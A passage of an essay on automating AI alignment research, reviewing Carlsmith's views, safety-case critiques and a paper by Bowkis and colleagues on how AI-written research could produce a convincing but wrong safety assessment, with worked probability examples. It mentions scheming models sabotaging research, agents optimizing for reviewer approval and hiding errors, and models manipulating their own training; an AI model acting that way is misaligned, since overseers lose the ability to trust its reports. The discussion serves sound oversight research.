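Critics in the same discussion doubted that researchers can postpone conceptual work in this way. One had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. The critic attributed the lower figure to researchers who measured how fast the chemical leaves the gap between two cells and wrongly assumed that it leaves mainly by being reabsorbed. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers, so someone has to realize that the lower one measures something else. The critic expected that some well-known alignment experiments have the same flaw.

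This is consistent with Carlsmith's definition, under which the new explanation counts as ordinary science because biologists could test it once someone proposed it. But the critic's example shows that reviewers can't rely on experimental results alone to train a good researcher. Rewarding a system for repeatable measurements would do little to train it to determine what they measured. Carlsmith expects companies to work on this skill anyway, because an AI system needs it to do useful biology.

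Another commenter thought the history of science supports a version of Carlsmith's distinction. In this view, a few perceptive scientists often work out the truth early from indirect hints, then collect more and more direct evidence until everyone else has to agree. Philosophers can't settle arguments this way, so bad ideas survive and their supporters hire people who share them.

Researchers who work on safety cases raise a more direct challenge. Suppose an AI agent develops a training method that no person has examined, and people rely on tests of the resulting model to judge its safety. They then need an argument that an unsafe model can't pass these tests, even though the agent has tried thousands of ways to pass them. If people don't trust the agent's reasoning, they have to write this argument themselves. It needs as much scrutiny as the argument for a method that people designed from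 scratch, so testing doesn't save them the hardest part of the work.

These researchers grant that automation could make progress much faster, but they recommend writing the argument before launching the agents and asking whether it would also support a simpler setup. For example, an agent might have complete freedom to design situations that tempt a model to misbehave. If people can explain why that would expose an unsafe model, the same explanation may work for a program that only rewrites inputs in search of bad behavior, and such a program is much easier to analyze.

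The challenge seems right about what people have to justify, but it may overstate the work involved. One argument about a test can cover every method that goes through it, as when Anthropic's agents submitted 1,601 methods to the same scoring procedure. The argument gets weaker as agents make more attempts to pass, so people would have to revise it, but they wouldn't need a new one for each method. Carlsmith agrees that any safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk, but is cautiously optimistic that building the first expert-level AI alignment researcher won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much conceptual work that would take, which nobody has measured.

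### Errors without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues examine how combining evidence in this way could produce an overall safety assessment that is convincing but wrong, even though every agent does its job. They set aside two familiar worries, that a scheming AI system sabotages the research and that nobody finds a way to align the next system, in which case people would at least know that they had failed.

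Scientists have made mistakes like this before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. They were able to correct the error because later experiments could expose it. In alignment, developers may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake, so Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents have to get these judgments right the first time.

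The paper gives five reasons why errors in AI-written research may be harder to find than those in human research:

- **Optimization for approval.** Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested, which a human researcher is unlikely to do. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from clues that no reviewer would think to check.
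- **Shared errors.** Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.
- **Volume.** Agents can produce far more research than people, which puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly and makes it harder to see how the results depend on each other.
- **Arguments that people can't follow.** A method for aligning superintelligence may rely on concepts that no person understands.

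These reasons are plausible but are predictions. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch. Some unfamiliar mistakes may also stand out because they are odd, and a program can search for revealing file names once someone has thought of the problem. The last reason is the hardest to answer, because better reviewing doesn't help with an argument that reviewers can't understand.

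The problem could grow once agents also design the measurements. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, people chose the score and agents tried to raise it. If an agent designs a score with a subtle flaw, every later project that uses that score inherits the flaw.

### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers share an assumption, such as a particular theory of how training shapes a model's character, they may all be misleading for the same reason.

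Some numbers show how much this matters. Suppose reviewers start with a 50 percent risk that the model is scheming. Each paper reports a test that a model passes for certain if it isn't scheming and one time in three if it is, so each pass favors "safe" by 3 to 1. If the model passes all ten tests and the results are independent, the odds in favor of safety are 3^10, or 59,049 to 1, and

risk = 1 / (1 + 3^10) ≈ 0.002 percent

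Now suppose all ten tests rest on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, and that if it is false, any model will pass all of them. The chance that a scheming model passes n tests is then 0.8/3^n + 0.2, while a safe model still passes for certain:

risk = (0.8/3^n + 0.2) / (1 + 0.8/3^n + 0.2)

| Number of papers | Risk if independent | Risk with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
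| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 32% |
| 2 | 10% | 22% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 17% |

Papers after the third barely reduce the risk, and even a thousand would leave it at about 17 percent. This is more than 10 percent, half of the original 20, because the results also make the assumption less credible. Ten passes are certain if the assumption is false, but if it is true they occur only when the model is safe. Ten passes therefore raise the chance that the assumption is false from 20 percent to about 33, and in that case the risk is still 50 percent.

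Reviewers who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 10,000. They could rerun every experiment and check every calculation without finding an error. Assuming the worst about missing evidence wouldn't help either, because the agents could have disclosed every result they had.

The calculation depends on how often the tests would pass if the assumption were false. If each test then had an independent 50 percent chance of passing, ten passes in a row would be strong evidence that the assumption was true, and the risk would be only about 0.03 percent. Shared assumptions are therefore most dangerous when the tests would pass even if the assumptions were false. Agents trained on approval may tend to settle on such assumptions, since favorable results please reviewers.

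Reviewers would gain far more from testing the shared assumption than from asking for more papers. Reducing the chance that it is false from 20 percent to 5 percent would lower the risk to about 5 percent. They could also ask for papers that rely on different assumptions. If five papers relied on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 20 percent chance of being false, the risk would be about 4 percent.

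To do either, reviewers have to know what the papers have in common. Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to the agents, to biases that human reviewers share, and to common methods and concepts. It is easy to spot when two papers use the same technique, but other links may appear only in larger groups of papers, no two of which seem related. A new model ability can also link papers suddenly. If a model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

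Basing the assessment on a few key papers would simplify the problem, but if an agent picks them, reviewers have to trust its choice. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which others and use it to calculate the overall probability. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help. But a network can include only the links that someone has identified, so whether it is complete is another conceptual question.

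### Two remedies and their open problems

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents to make judgments that people can't reliably grade. The first is to train them on a related task that people can grade and hope the skill carries over, which is close to Carlsmith's plan. For instance, developers who want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that does this well may have learned what makes models honest or dishonest.

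However, the agent would learn only what those tests measure. If they don't measure honesty, it will become good at predicting a misleading score. Developers chose the easier task because they couldn't grade the harder one, so they also can't check directly whether the skill has carried over. They would need either a theory that reliably predicts how training generalizes or a better way to grade the harder task.

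Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers have always had reliable feedback on models' writing, because people can recognize good writing even though they can't define it. Developers lack such feedback for judging how much an experiment reveals about scheming so, they argue, current models' skill at writing doesn't show that training on checkable tasks is enough.

The second remedy is scalable oversight, which helps people grade work that is too hard for them to judge unaided, usually by splitting it into smaller questions. Some of these will still need judgment, and experts may disagree about them. For example, they may disagree about how relevant an experiment on a model with a planted flaw is to the model that developers want to deploy. Splitting helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

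People then have to combine the answers. Existing methods mostly assume this step is simple, as it is when a conclusion follows logically from its parts. In a safety assessment, the parts are probabilities with shared sources of error, and Bowkis and colleagues find no existing method that combines them satisfactorily. Correct answers to the smaller questions could therefore still produce the 0.002 percent in the example instead of the 17 percent.

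The paper proposes several experiments on these problems. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from finished projects that are too recent to be in their training data, and see whether the agents reach the same conclusions as people did. They could test whether agents can forecast events that depend on each other. One team could have an agent hide errors across a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tried to find them.

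Bowkis and colleagues also suggest replacing a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it found. Researchers would score these studies by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. Reviewers would have much less to read and fewer links to trace. But if the original papers shared a false assumption, new studies that let the agent predict their conclusions perfectly would reproduce the error.
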